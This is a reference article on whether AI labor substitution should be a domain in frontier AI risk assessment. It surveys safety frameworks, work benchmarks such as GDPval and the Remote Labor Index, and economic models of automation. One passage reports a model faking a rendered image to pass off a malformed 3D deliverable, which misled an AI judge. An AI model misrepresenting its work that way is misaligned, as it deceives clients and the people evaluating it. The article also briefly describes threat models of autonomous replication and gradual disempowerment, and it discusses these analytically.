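# Economic disruption and labor substitution as a domain for AI risk assessment

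## What does it mean to assess AI for economic disruption?

In the debate over AI risk, economic disruption means large and fast changes in employment, wages or the distribution of income that AI causes. Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems, but they do not treat the ability to do paid human work the same way. Some researchers and policy writers think someone should, because replacing human labor fast enough could do harm on a scale comparable to those other dangers. Others think automation is a matter for economic policy, as it has been since the introduction of the power loom, and should not be part of safety testing.

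### How a risk domain works

A risk domain is a class of harm for which developers or governments systematically assess AI models. Developers set out most of the rules in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which severe risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a set level of capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation research group METR, compares the policies of twelve companies. The policies differ considerably, and only nine have explicit capability thresholds. A complete framework has four parts: a description of how harm could happen, a test for the capability needed to cause it, a threshold for that capability, and a safeguard that the developer must apply once a model crosses the threshold.

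Cyberattacks make a good example, because OpenAI went through all four steps in public in August and September 2026 with a model named Astra.

Safety staff call a story of how a model could cause harm a threat model. In one from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that could find and exploit flaws in any software would let a single attacker hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. A threat model can describe harm that has never occurred, and OpenAI accepts in the same document that it may need strong safeguards against such harm.

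Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer. Astra scored 39% on that version, against 5.5% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when experts set Astra to work on a hardened browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer.

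OpenAI has two thresholds in each domain, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It acted on that possibility, and by September 1 it had concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

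A model's risk level determines which safeguards it needs, so a test result can delay its development or release. A model rated High needs protections before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, monitored the model's reasoning, and delayed parts of its development and release. When Astra came out in September, it refused advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept attacks, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to its strongest cyber abilities.

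Many of the thresholds are comparative. OpenAI's High level for biology, for example, depends on how much a model adds to what a novice could do with the tools of 2021, an addition usually called uplift. The arrangement also rests largely on the developer's own decisions. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration of the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company can also change its rules, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that it was doing so by mid-August. The thresholds above come from the April 2025 version.

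### Substitution, augmentation and exposure

Carrying this machinery over to jobs takes some vocabulary, and customer service representatives can illustrate all of it.

Labor substitution occurs when AI does work that employers would otherwise pay people to do, so that the same output takes less human labor. Suppose a phone company has 100 representatives who answer 5,000 calls a day, 50 each. It installs an AI agent that resolves 3,000 of those calls without human help. The company now needs 40 representatives for the remaining 2,000.

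Augmentation means that AI raises a worker's output while the worker stays in the job. Suppose instead that the representatives still take every call, but AI looks up the accounts and drafts the answers, so each handles 75 calls a day. If better service increases the total to 7,500 calls a day, all 100 still have work. If the total stays at 5,000, the company needs only 67. In that case, the tool augments 67 people and substitutes for 33. A developer's description of a product as an assistant is therefore weak evidence about its effect on employment.

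Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI, Richmond (2026) judged that AI may already be able to do almost all, and perhaps all, of the tasks of representatives who work remotely. But exposure does not account for whether phone companies have bought AI systems, or for the many customers who still prefer to talk to a person. Richmond calls exposure alone too blunt to predict which jobs will face disruption soon.

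Economic disruption is a matter of scale and speed. One phone company that cuts 60 customer service jobs has not caused economic disruption. It would be disruption if most employers of customer service representatives made similar cuts within two years, and the dismissed workers then drove down wages in the other jobs they took. There is no accepted line between ordinary change and disruption, which makes it hard to set a threshold.

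### Scores without thresholds

Developers measure how well their models perform paid work and publish the results as good news. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the model had matched or beaten human experts 70.9% of the time on GDPval, OpenAI's own set of professional tasks. Astra's cyber scores had delayed it for weeks, but its launch page promoted its work scores under the heading "Professional". These included 41.4% on AutomationBench, against 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

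No safeguard depended on the work scores, because the published frameworks contain no threshold for job loss. METR lists the threats that each of the twelve policies covers. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and job loss does not appear. Nor is it among the four risk categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest, with a threshold for models that could replace all of the company's own research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, but that threshold addresses the risk of runaway AI progress rather than job loss.

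Leaving job loss out of a safety framework is not necessarily a mistake, because these frameworks omit many real harms. Anthropic, for example, addresses concerns short of catastrophe through its usage rules and its research on societal impacts. Listing job loss alongside biological weapons would require the first of the four steps, a plausible account of how lost jobs could lead to severe harm.

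Jess Whittlestone's essay *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* starts from a 2023 Senate hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman's own statement about superhuman intelligence as a threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that he may have had the effect on jobs in mind. Altman had meant extinction, and people on Twitter mocked the senator. Whittlestone grants that the mockery was reasonable but wonders whether the two threats are so different.

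Her argument, which she takes from a paper on "gradual disempowerment", is roughly that earlier automation moved people from one kind of work to another, but AI could shrink the economic role of human labor altogether if it did most cognitive tasks more efficiently than people. People would then have little power over an economy that hardly needed them, while AI systems came to control more of the resources and make more of the decisions. In the worst case, even without an attack on anyone, the economy would serve AI-centered activity so thoroughly that the infrastructure and supply chains people need to survive would fall into neglect.

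Whittlestone states three assumptions behind the story: AI becomes better than people at most cognitive tasks, most valuable work is actually automated, and people fail to keep high-level control of the AI systems in the economy. She considers these assumptions debatable but not unreasonable. Testing a model could check only the first, because the second depends on employers, customers and regulators, and the third on political institutions. A commenter on the essay argues that AI that can do everything people do today need not leave them idle, because people keep inventing new mental tasks, as they once invented reading and programming. The commenter still thought the danger was real, because the speed of change leaves little time to adapt.

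Whittlestone's short essay gives no probabilities or dates. It mainly argues for investigating how job loss could lead to loss of power. Whittlestone thinks this question is neglected, and suspects that people who worry about extreme AI risks see jobs as outside their area or as already getting plenty of attention.

If she is right about what is at stake, the number of lost jobs would be a poor measure of it. Some jobs would matter more than others, and she suggests asking whether humans should keep certain roles in politics, the economy and infrastructure. A universal basic income would replace lost wages but would not address the loss of power. One measurement she mentions is AI's share of GDP, which would have to come from economic statistics because developers could not determine it from a model before release.

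### Gate, indicator or input

People who say that the ability to automate work should count as a safety matter can mean three quite different things.

Assessing AI for economic disruption may mean that a model's release should depend on the result. A developer would test whether the model can do, say, a representative's job at a fraction of the cost and, if it can, hold the model back until some safeguard is in place. OpenAI did this with Astra's cyber abilities, both testing them and holding the model back until safeguards were in place.

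They may mean that economic disruption should be a risk indicator, a measurement tracked and reported because it gives warning of harm. The developer or a government institute would run the same test and pass the result to outsiders such as labor ministries and legislators, but the model would go on sale whatever the result. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, comes close to this position. It calls the danger of job displacement "j-risk" and argues that it gets too little attention in AI policy debates. It urges lawmakers to gather more information on AI's effects on labor and to build economic security programs that respond faster, neither of which would hold back a model's release.

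Or they may mean only that work tests should inform the assessment of other risks, without making jobs a separate domain. For example, several frameworks cover autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself across servers and keeps itself running. METR's description of this threat includes earning the money to pay for it, which a model could do through paid customer service work. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is already, in effect, a test of labor substitution in one profession.

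The rest of this reference tests each of the three separately because the same evidence bears on them differently. If highly exposed jobs turned out to disappear only rarely, the case for the gate would be badly weakened, since a developer would be delaying a useful product because of a poor predictor. The 
indicator would be weakened less, because a warning that is often wrong can still be worth having if it takes little effort to produce and somebody is ready to act on it. The use of work tests in judging autonomous replication would be almost unaffected, because a model can earn money whether or not anyone loses a job.

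## How is AI's ability to do paid work measured?

Gates, risk indicators and assessments of other dangers would all require measuring how well AI does paid work. The main way to measure this is the occupational task evaluation, which has a model do tasks from real occupations and compares its work with that of professionals. Exposure estimates, by contrast, rely on someone's judgment of what AI could do with a task.

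OpenAI's GDPval is the best-known test of AI's ability to do paid work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) justify it as an early measurement. Statistics on adoption and growth lag behind a new technology's invention, sometimes by decades, but a developer can test what a model can do before anyone uses it for work.

### From nine sectors to 1,320 tasks

To choose occupations for GDPval, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of United States GDP. Within each sector, it looked for mostly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total wages. O*NET, a Department of Labor database, lists the tasks of each occupation, and OpenAI had GPT-4o, one of its older models, label each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, weighted by their importance, frequency and relevance. This left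 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Up to 40% of the work in these occupations can therefore be non-digital, which GDPval does not test.

Professionals then wrote tasks based on their own work. They needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average, and fewer than one in ten applicants passed the selection process. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced in response, such as a spreadsheet, report, drawing or video. Reviewers checked every task at least three times.

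The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the prompts and files for 220 of them, five for each occupation, and based its launch scores on those. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average, though half of the tasks in the full set take four hours or less. The public tasks involve 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities, but only 208 (14%) of the 1,470 specific O*NET tasks the paper counts.

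### One task from prompt to verdict

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces in full one public task for audio and video technicians. A touring band with five members needs a stage plot, a one-page plan showing the crew at each venue where everything goes. The two lead singers hear themselves through earpieces, so the signal from each of their microphones must be split between the earpiece and the venue's mixing desk. The drummer also sings but wants a floor speaker rather than an earpiece, placed at about ten o'clock. The bass player has a microphone for talking to the audience and also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box. The plan must show all of this with icons, put the front of the stage at the bottom of the page, and have numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top.

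The model receives the prompt once, cannot ask questions, and returns a PDF. An expert in the occupation then reads the request and ranks two unlabeled PDFs, one from the model and one from a human technician. A good-looking plan can still lose because of a detail. For example, stage right is the performers' right, which is the left-hand side of this page. If the model mixed them up, it would put the bass player's amplifier at the wrong end of the stage, and the grader would probably prefer the human's plan, which would count as a loss for the model. If both plans would serve the crew equally well, the grader can call a tie.

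Graders spent more than an hour on each comparison, on average, and had to explain their choices. For the launch, every model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of nine verdicts per task and 1,980 per model. The grading was not perfectly blind, because the writing could hint at which model produced it. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

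### What "win or tie" means

The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's deliverable beat or equaled the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 came first at launch with 47.6%, so graders preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4%. Among OpenAI's own models, the paper reports win rates rising from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. OpenAI designed and ran the test, so a competitor's model coming first is some reassurance that the test doesn't favor OpenAI's models.

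Scores then rose quickly. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), the research group Epoch AI's comparison of three such tests, reports that GPT-5.2 scored 71% in December 2025 and that the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026.

When ties count as successes, a model exactly as good as the professionals scores above 50%. If graders called a tie in a fifth of comparisons, such a model would win 40%, tie 20% and lose 40%, for a score of 60%. GPT-5.2 did better than parity, with 50% wins, 21% ties and 29% losses. GPT-5.2 Pro had 60% wins and 14% ties, so the two models were further apart than their headline scores of 71% and 74% suggest.

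A score of 74% counts the model's wins and ties against human work, so it doesn't measure the share of jobs, or of the tasks in any one job, that the model can do. It also doesn't measure how many of the model's deliverables were fit to use, because two poor documents can tie and a deliverable that lost may still be usable. OpenAI had a second group of experts review the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, and their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were for bad or catastrophic work, including roughly 3% for catastrophic work, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In 23% of cases, the second expert thought GPT-5's version was better than the human's.

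The graders' verdicts are noisy. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 for a model win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and define the agreement between two graders as one minus the difference between their scores. Agreement between human experts averaged 71% by this measure, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked winners by tossing a coin. Random disagreement pulls scores toward the middle, which makes weak models look better and strong models look worse than they are.

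### Grading without people

Paying experts for hour-long comparisons is expensive, so OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. Agreement was lower when it graded OpenAI's own stronger models, which is consistent with earlier findings that models tend to favor their own answers. OpenAI still recommends human graders, and it excludes 12 of the 220 public tasks from automated grading because the grader cannot handle them reliably.

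Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs its own variant of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. Every model works with the same tools, including a web browser. A panel of AI judges compares the deliverables of two models at a time, and Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 1830. The margins of error are around 26 points, too large to rank the top three reliably.

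These ratings are relative. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 points. Under the standard Elo formula, Opus 5.5's lead of 266 points means judges would prefer its work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. The lead does not measure how often they would prefer Opus 5.5's work to a professional's.

The scale has also changed. Claude Fable 5 scored 1932 in early June (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A week later, Artificial Analysis released a second version with human work as the baseline, and in September it re-anchored the scale again. The leading score is therefore lower in November than in June, although the models have improved.

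GDPval is becoming less useful for telling the best models apart. Brand and Burnham judged it the closest of their three tests to saturation, the point at which models run out of room to score higher. The highest achievable score is unclear, because on some tasks the professional's work leaves little to improve. The tasks are also becoming outdated. More than half depend on web research, and about 5% assume a date that has now passed. For example, one requires an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025, which is easier to write now that the period is over.

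Anyone can download the 220 public tasks, so a developer could train a model on them or on close imitations. This is a weakness of the test, but it doesn't show that any developer has done so. Artificial Analysis (2026) has been adding private test data to its main index to make gaming harder, and the current index no longer includes GDPval-AA.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test made up of projects that clients had already paid for. Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built the test. It came out in October 2025, a few weeks after GDPval, and its results were very different from GDPval's. The best AI agent (a model that works through many steps with software tools) completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard.

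The projects described on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page come from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. The team collected 550 projects and kept 240. Each includes the client's brief, the freelancer's starting files, the finished work, the time it took and the price. One brief is for a 60-second cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover. Another is for a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of its features. Half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less, and half cost $200 or less, but some very long ones raise the average time to 29 hours. The team published ten projects and kept 230 private, which makes it harder to train a model specifically for this test than for GDPval's public tasks.

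Three trained evaluators judge whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it, and the majority verdict counts. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. This is not clearly better than GDPval's 71%, because agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

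At launch the top agent was Manus, a commercial product, while GPT-5 scored 1.67%. Evaluators marked 46% of the failed projects as poor quality, including some childlike work, and 36% as incomplete, with missing files or videos that ended early. In some projects, the design of a house differed between views. Most of the successful projects involved audio editing, logos and advertising images, report writing or data retrieval.

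Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. One of the model's failures shows how the standard works. A client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a differently shaped stone, with a 3D model and photorealistic images in two colors of gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models and looked convincing at first glance, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that a client would not accept it as finished work.

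The latest scores from Scale Labs, in October 2026, are 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.92% for Claude Fable 5.1. The top two differ by one project out of 240.

Part of the rise from 2.5% to 21.25% is due to changes in the test conditions rather than better models. In the first round, agents had one hour and $30 of computing per project, and little of the relevant software came preinstalled. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. Still, Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% in the same kind of setup as Fable 5, so the newer model probably accounts for much of the rise.

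The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, with worse results than OpenAI had. The team calibrated the judge on older models, where it matched the human verdicts. On new models it overstated the automation rate to more than double the human figure: 17.9% instead of 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% instead of 8.33% for Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a malformed, untextured block. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around to notice this, and AI judges are bad at that for the same reason AI workers are.

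The judge did put the models in nearly the right order. This gives some support to GDPval-AA, which uses AI judges only to rank models against each other. But the results weigh against using AI judges as a low-cost way to check whether a model has crossed an absolute threshold.

### Why one test gave 74% and the other 4%

In February 2026, the best model on GDPval scored 74%, while the best on the Remote Labor Index scored 4%. If a government had set a threshold of 50% on a test of paid work, AI would already have passed it on GDPval but would have been far below it on the Remote Labor Index.

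The kind of work probably explains most of the gap. GDPval's tasks are largely research and writing, and the deliverables are mostly office documents. The Remote Labor Index team selected projects whose results evaluators could see or hear, so the test leans heavily toward video, 3D models, architecture and design. AI models are weaker with images and sound than with text. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents also had to use less capable software, because Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on the Linux machines they were given.

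The evidence is mixed on whether task length explains the difference, though the freelance projects take about four times as long on average as GDPval tasks. On GDPval, models do worse as tasks get longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate stays flat or rises slightly with the hours a human needed. Transcribing a piece of music can be quick for a skilled person but beyond current models, while a model can produce in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours. For this reason, the Center for AI Safety does not summarize its results as a time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete.

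The Remote Labor Index also uses freelance projects that clients paid for, whereas professionals wrote GDPval's tasks for the benchmark, drawing on real work. Brand and Burnham consider the Remote Labor Index more realistic for this reason, but they note that freelancers received only $41 on average for handing over an old project, which may have been too little for them to take much care.

Each number covers only some kinds of paid work. GDPval is the better guide to what AI can do for an office worker who prepares reports and spreadsheets, and the Remote Labor Index is the better guide to what it can do for someone who hires an animator. Neither is much use for the customer service representatives at the phone company. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require direct contact with clients, such as customer service. GDPval has a task in which a government agency representative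 answers one inquiry about a retirement savings plan by email, but it has no task in which the customer writes back.

### Colleagues, clutter and missing information

Patwardhan and colleagues call GDPval a limited first cut of knowledge work. It leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on a lot of unwritten know-how, personal data, a company's own software or communication between people. The model gets one attempt, with everything it needs in the prompt. The paper acknowledges that workers often have to put effort into finding out what the task is.

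To test how much the detail in prompts matters, OpenAI cut them to 42% of their length on average by removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. In contrast, its win rate rose by five percentage points when OpenAI told it to check its files thoroughly before submitting them and improved the surrounding tools.

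Several later tests include some of the disorder of real work that earlier ones left out. APEX-Agents, from Mercor, a company that hires professionals to help train and test AI, has 480 tasks for investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. In one, a model must determine whether a data breach exposed personal data under European privacy law. The relevant files are in a folder with material on another client and on privacy laws from outside Europe. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of facts and does not compare it with a human's work. The best model scored 30% in February 2026, but Mercor had deliberately made the tasks hard for AI, so the score may understate how well models would do on an ordinary day's work in those professions.

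AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis keeps private, has 91 tasks from four business projects that each last several weeks. The projects include thousands of files, such as chat logs, interview transcripts and board papers. But the model cannot ask anyone questions, and it does each task separately, without its own earlier work to build on.

Which of two models scores higher can depend on whether the test is tidy or messy. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase but about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA. The lower score may be partly because Astra took only 24 steps per GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

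In AutomationBench, by the software company Zapier, the model works in simulated copies of programs such as Gmail, Salesforce and Zendesk. A script checks whether it left the right records in the right state, so nobody has to judge a deliverable. These tasks come closer to the clerical side of a customer service job. However, the scoring rules matter a great deal. Astra scored 41.4% at launch but 69% on the Artificial Analysis version, which uses private tasks and gives partial credit unless the model breaks something it should have left alone.

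A separate Scale Labs test, HiL-Bench, measures whether agents notice that information is missing and ask a useful question about it. Meta's Muse Wonder leads with about 80%, and Astra scores 65%. None of these tests covers a whole job, but together they cover more of one than GDPval does.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study, covers a broad range of work but does not use realistic files. It draws more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET and uses over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers to test whether AI's abilities jump suddenly in narrow areas or improve gradually across many. It found little sign of sudden jumps. Results from the Remote Labor Index fit this finding less well, since Fable 5 nearly doubled the score of Opus 4.8, but the MIT tasks include no video or 3D design. If progress on text-based work is as gradual as the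 study found, regular testing should give some warning before models become good at a particular occupation, but the scores will not show an obvious place to put a threshold.

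## Why does doing the tasks not mean replacing the worker?

Even if a model beats professionals in most comparisons, an employer still has to work out how many of them the firm could do without. That depends on how long people spend checking the model's work, how the tasks in a job depend on each other, whether customers buy more when prices fall, and how quickly the firm can change. The same test score can therefore be consistent with either fewer jobs or more.

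### The cost of checking

Patwardhan and colleagues did part of this calculation for GDPval's public tasks. They imagine a professional who lets the model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

E[T] = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time a person needs to review its work, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the professional would need without AI.

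Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review the model's output. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a professional, so it took about 4.5 minutes, and it won 39% of comparisons outright. If the professional reviews every output and redoes the other 61% of tasks, the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Using the model therefore makes the professional only 1.12 times faster and lowers the cost from $361 to about $307.

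GPT-4o won 12.5% of comparisons, so a professional who tried it first would need about 464 minutes, an hour more than one who worked without it. With these figures, trying AI first saves time only if its win rate is above about 28%.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of substitution. With GPT-5, human time per task falls from 404 minutes to 355, so a firm with 100 such professionals and a fixed amount of work would need 88. At a win rate of 60%, which GPT-5.2 Pro later reached, the firm would need 67. If the model won every time, the firm would still need 27 people to review its work.

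These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The win rate leaves out ties and slightly inferior work that a firm could still use, and Patwardhan and colleagues do not count the time supervisors already spend reviewing human work. Both omissions make AI look less useful than it is. But the calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes and assumes the reviewer catches every failure, which makes AI look more useful than it is.

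### Ten steps at 90%

Most projects consist of many tasks that depend on each other. Suppose an agent must complete ten linked steps, gets each one right 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the project. If the mistakes are independent, it succeeds 0.9^10 of the time, or about 35%. To finish nine projects out of ten, it would need to get each step right about 99% of the time. A person could check every step, but would then have to spend time on ten reviews. The 35% is only an illustration, because real agents sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes, and one hard step may cause most of the failures.

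It also matters whether failures are predictable. If an agent always fails on the same tenth of customer calls, the phone company can send those calls to people, but if it fails on a random tenth, someone has to check them all. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others calls for developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

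The order of the steps matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps and calls an unbroken run of steps done by AI a chain. If AI can do the first five of ten steps, a person can take over once, at step six. If it can do only the odd-numbered steps, the work has to change hands after every step. Exposure is 50% in both cases, but the savings are likely to be much larger in the first. A firm might even give AI a step that a person does better, because the step falls in the middle of a chain. According to the paper, measures of exposure therefore need to account for how tasks are arranged as well as how many AI can do.

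### When the remaining tasks gain value

In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when this would make the job more productive and when it would just leave less work for fewer people.

One answer comes from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies together the quality of each task a worker does, so one badly done task can spoil the whole product. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this model to a worker with fixed hours, who can spend more of them on the remaining tasks when a machine takes over some of the others.

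Suppose a lawyer spends eight hours on a case, two each on interviewing the client, reviewing documents, researching the law and planning the strategy. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, with two hours' work having a quality of 1. The output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI takes over the document review and the research at the same quality, the lawyer has four hours for each of the other two tasks, and the output rises to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If AI did its two tasks only half as well as the lawyer, the output would still be 1.

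If output is the product of task qualities, a worker who splits h hours evenly across n tasks, adding quality a per hour, produces (ah/n)^n. If a machine does k of the tasks at quality θ, the worker can spend all h hours on the rest, and output becomes θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k). The worker's time is now worth more, so pay can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate job loss when tasks depend on each other in this way, because the indices add up tasks as if they were independent.

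This theoretical result depends on extra time improving the remaining work, but a four-hour interview may be little better than a two-hour one. The benefit may also go to someone other than the person whose tasks AI takes over. If a junior colleague used to review the documents, the senior lawyer gains and the junior has less to do. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) raises the possibility that experienced workers delegate to AI what they once delegated to junior staff.

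The O-ring effect gives little protection to jobs with few tasks. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by the economist Alex Imas and a co-author, compares a management consultant with a long-haul truck driver. The consultant is more exposed to AI but has seven or eight distinct tasks, and automating some of them leaves more time for clients. The driver mainly drives, so reliable self-driving trucks would leave the driver almost no other work to concentrate on.

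Wages and employment can also move in opposite directions. Gans describes work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson in which the effect depends on whether automation removes the expert or the routine part of a job. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify and wages can rise while employment falls. If software does the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest, and employment may rise while wages fall.

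### How much more customers buy

When every worker becomes more productive, the number of jobs depends on how much more customers buy. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works this out for a competitive industry. If productivity rises by a factor of A, competition brings the price down to 1/A of what it was. The elasticity of demand, e, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant, sales grow by a factor of A^e. Since each worker now produces A times as much, the labor needed changes by a factor of A^e / A = A^(e − 1).

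If productivity doubles (A = 2), the price halves. When the price elasticity of demand, e, is 0.5, sales rise by 41% and employment falls by about 29%. At e = 1, employment stays the same. At e = 1.5, sales rise by 183% and employment rises by about 41%. A firm that keeps its prices up will sell less and need fewer workers than these figures imply.

Actual productivity gains are usually smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts them at 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces. At e = 0.5, gains of that size would reduce employment by 7–12%.

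Elasticity can also change over time. During the nineteenth century, productivity in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as many workers. According to Bessen, lower prices greatly increased sales when many people could not afford all the clothes they wanted, but had little effect once people had enough clothes and curtains. Employment of production workers in the American broadwoven textile industry fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though foreign trade accounts for some of the loss. An occupation that grows in the first years of AI could therefore shrink later, even if the technology keeps developing in the same direction.

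Bessen's formula applies to technology that makes workers more productive, and he treats complete replacement as a separate case. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that higher demand creates jobs only if technology cannot easily replace the workers. If an AI agent can answer the extra calls, the phone company's business can double without hiring anyone.

### From invention to use

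Firms also have to adopt AI before it can affect their workers, and adoption takes time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and diffusion, in which people and organizations take up those products. They argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

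Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how they hired and trained them.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can hurt people. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a medical software company, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It used antibiotic prescriptions as one of its signals, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Regulators can keep such products off the market, and liability law gives hospitals and other employers a reason to keep a person in charge. Licensing has a similar effect. If the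 law requires a licensed engineer to approve the plans for a bridge, a firm needs that engineer no matter how good the AI's drawings are.

Organizations also depend on tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI developers will have to acquire much of it industry by industry, and sometimes company by company, while privacy rules and business secrecy limit what they can collect. They also warn against confusing access to AI with its use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. These figures illustrate the difference, but they are more than two years old and may not reflect current use.

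Software is a harder case for their theory, because AI is very good at it and few regulations restrict its use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. They argue that AI has mostly sped up the writing. A study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

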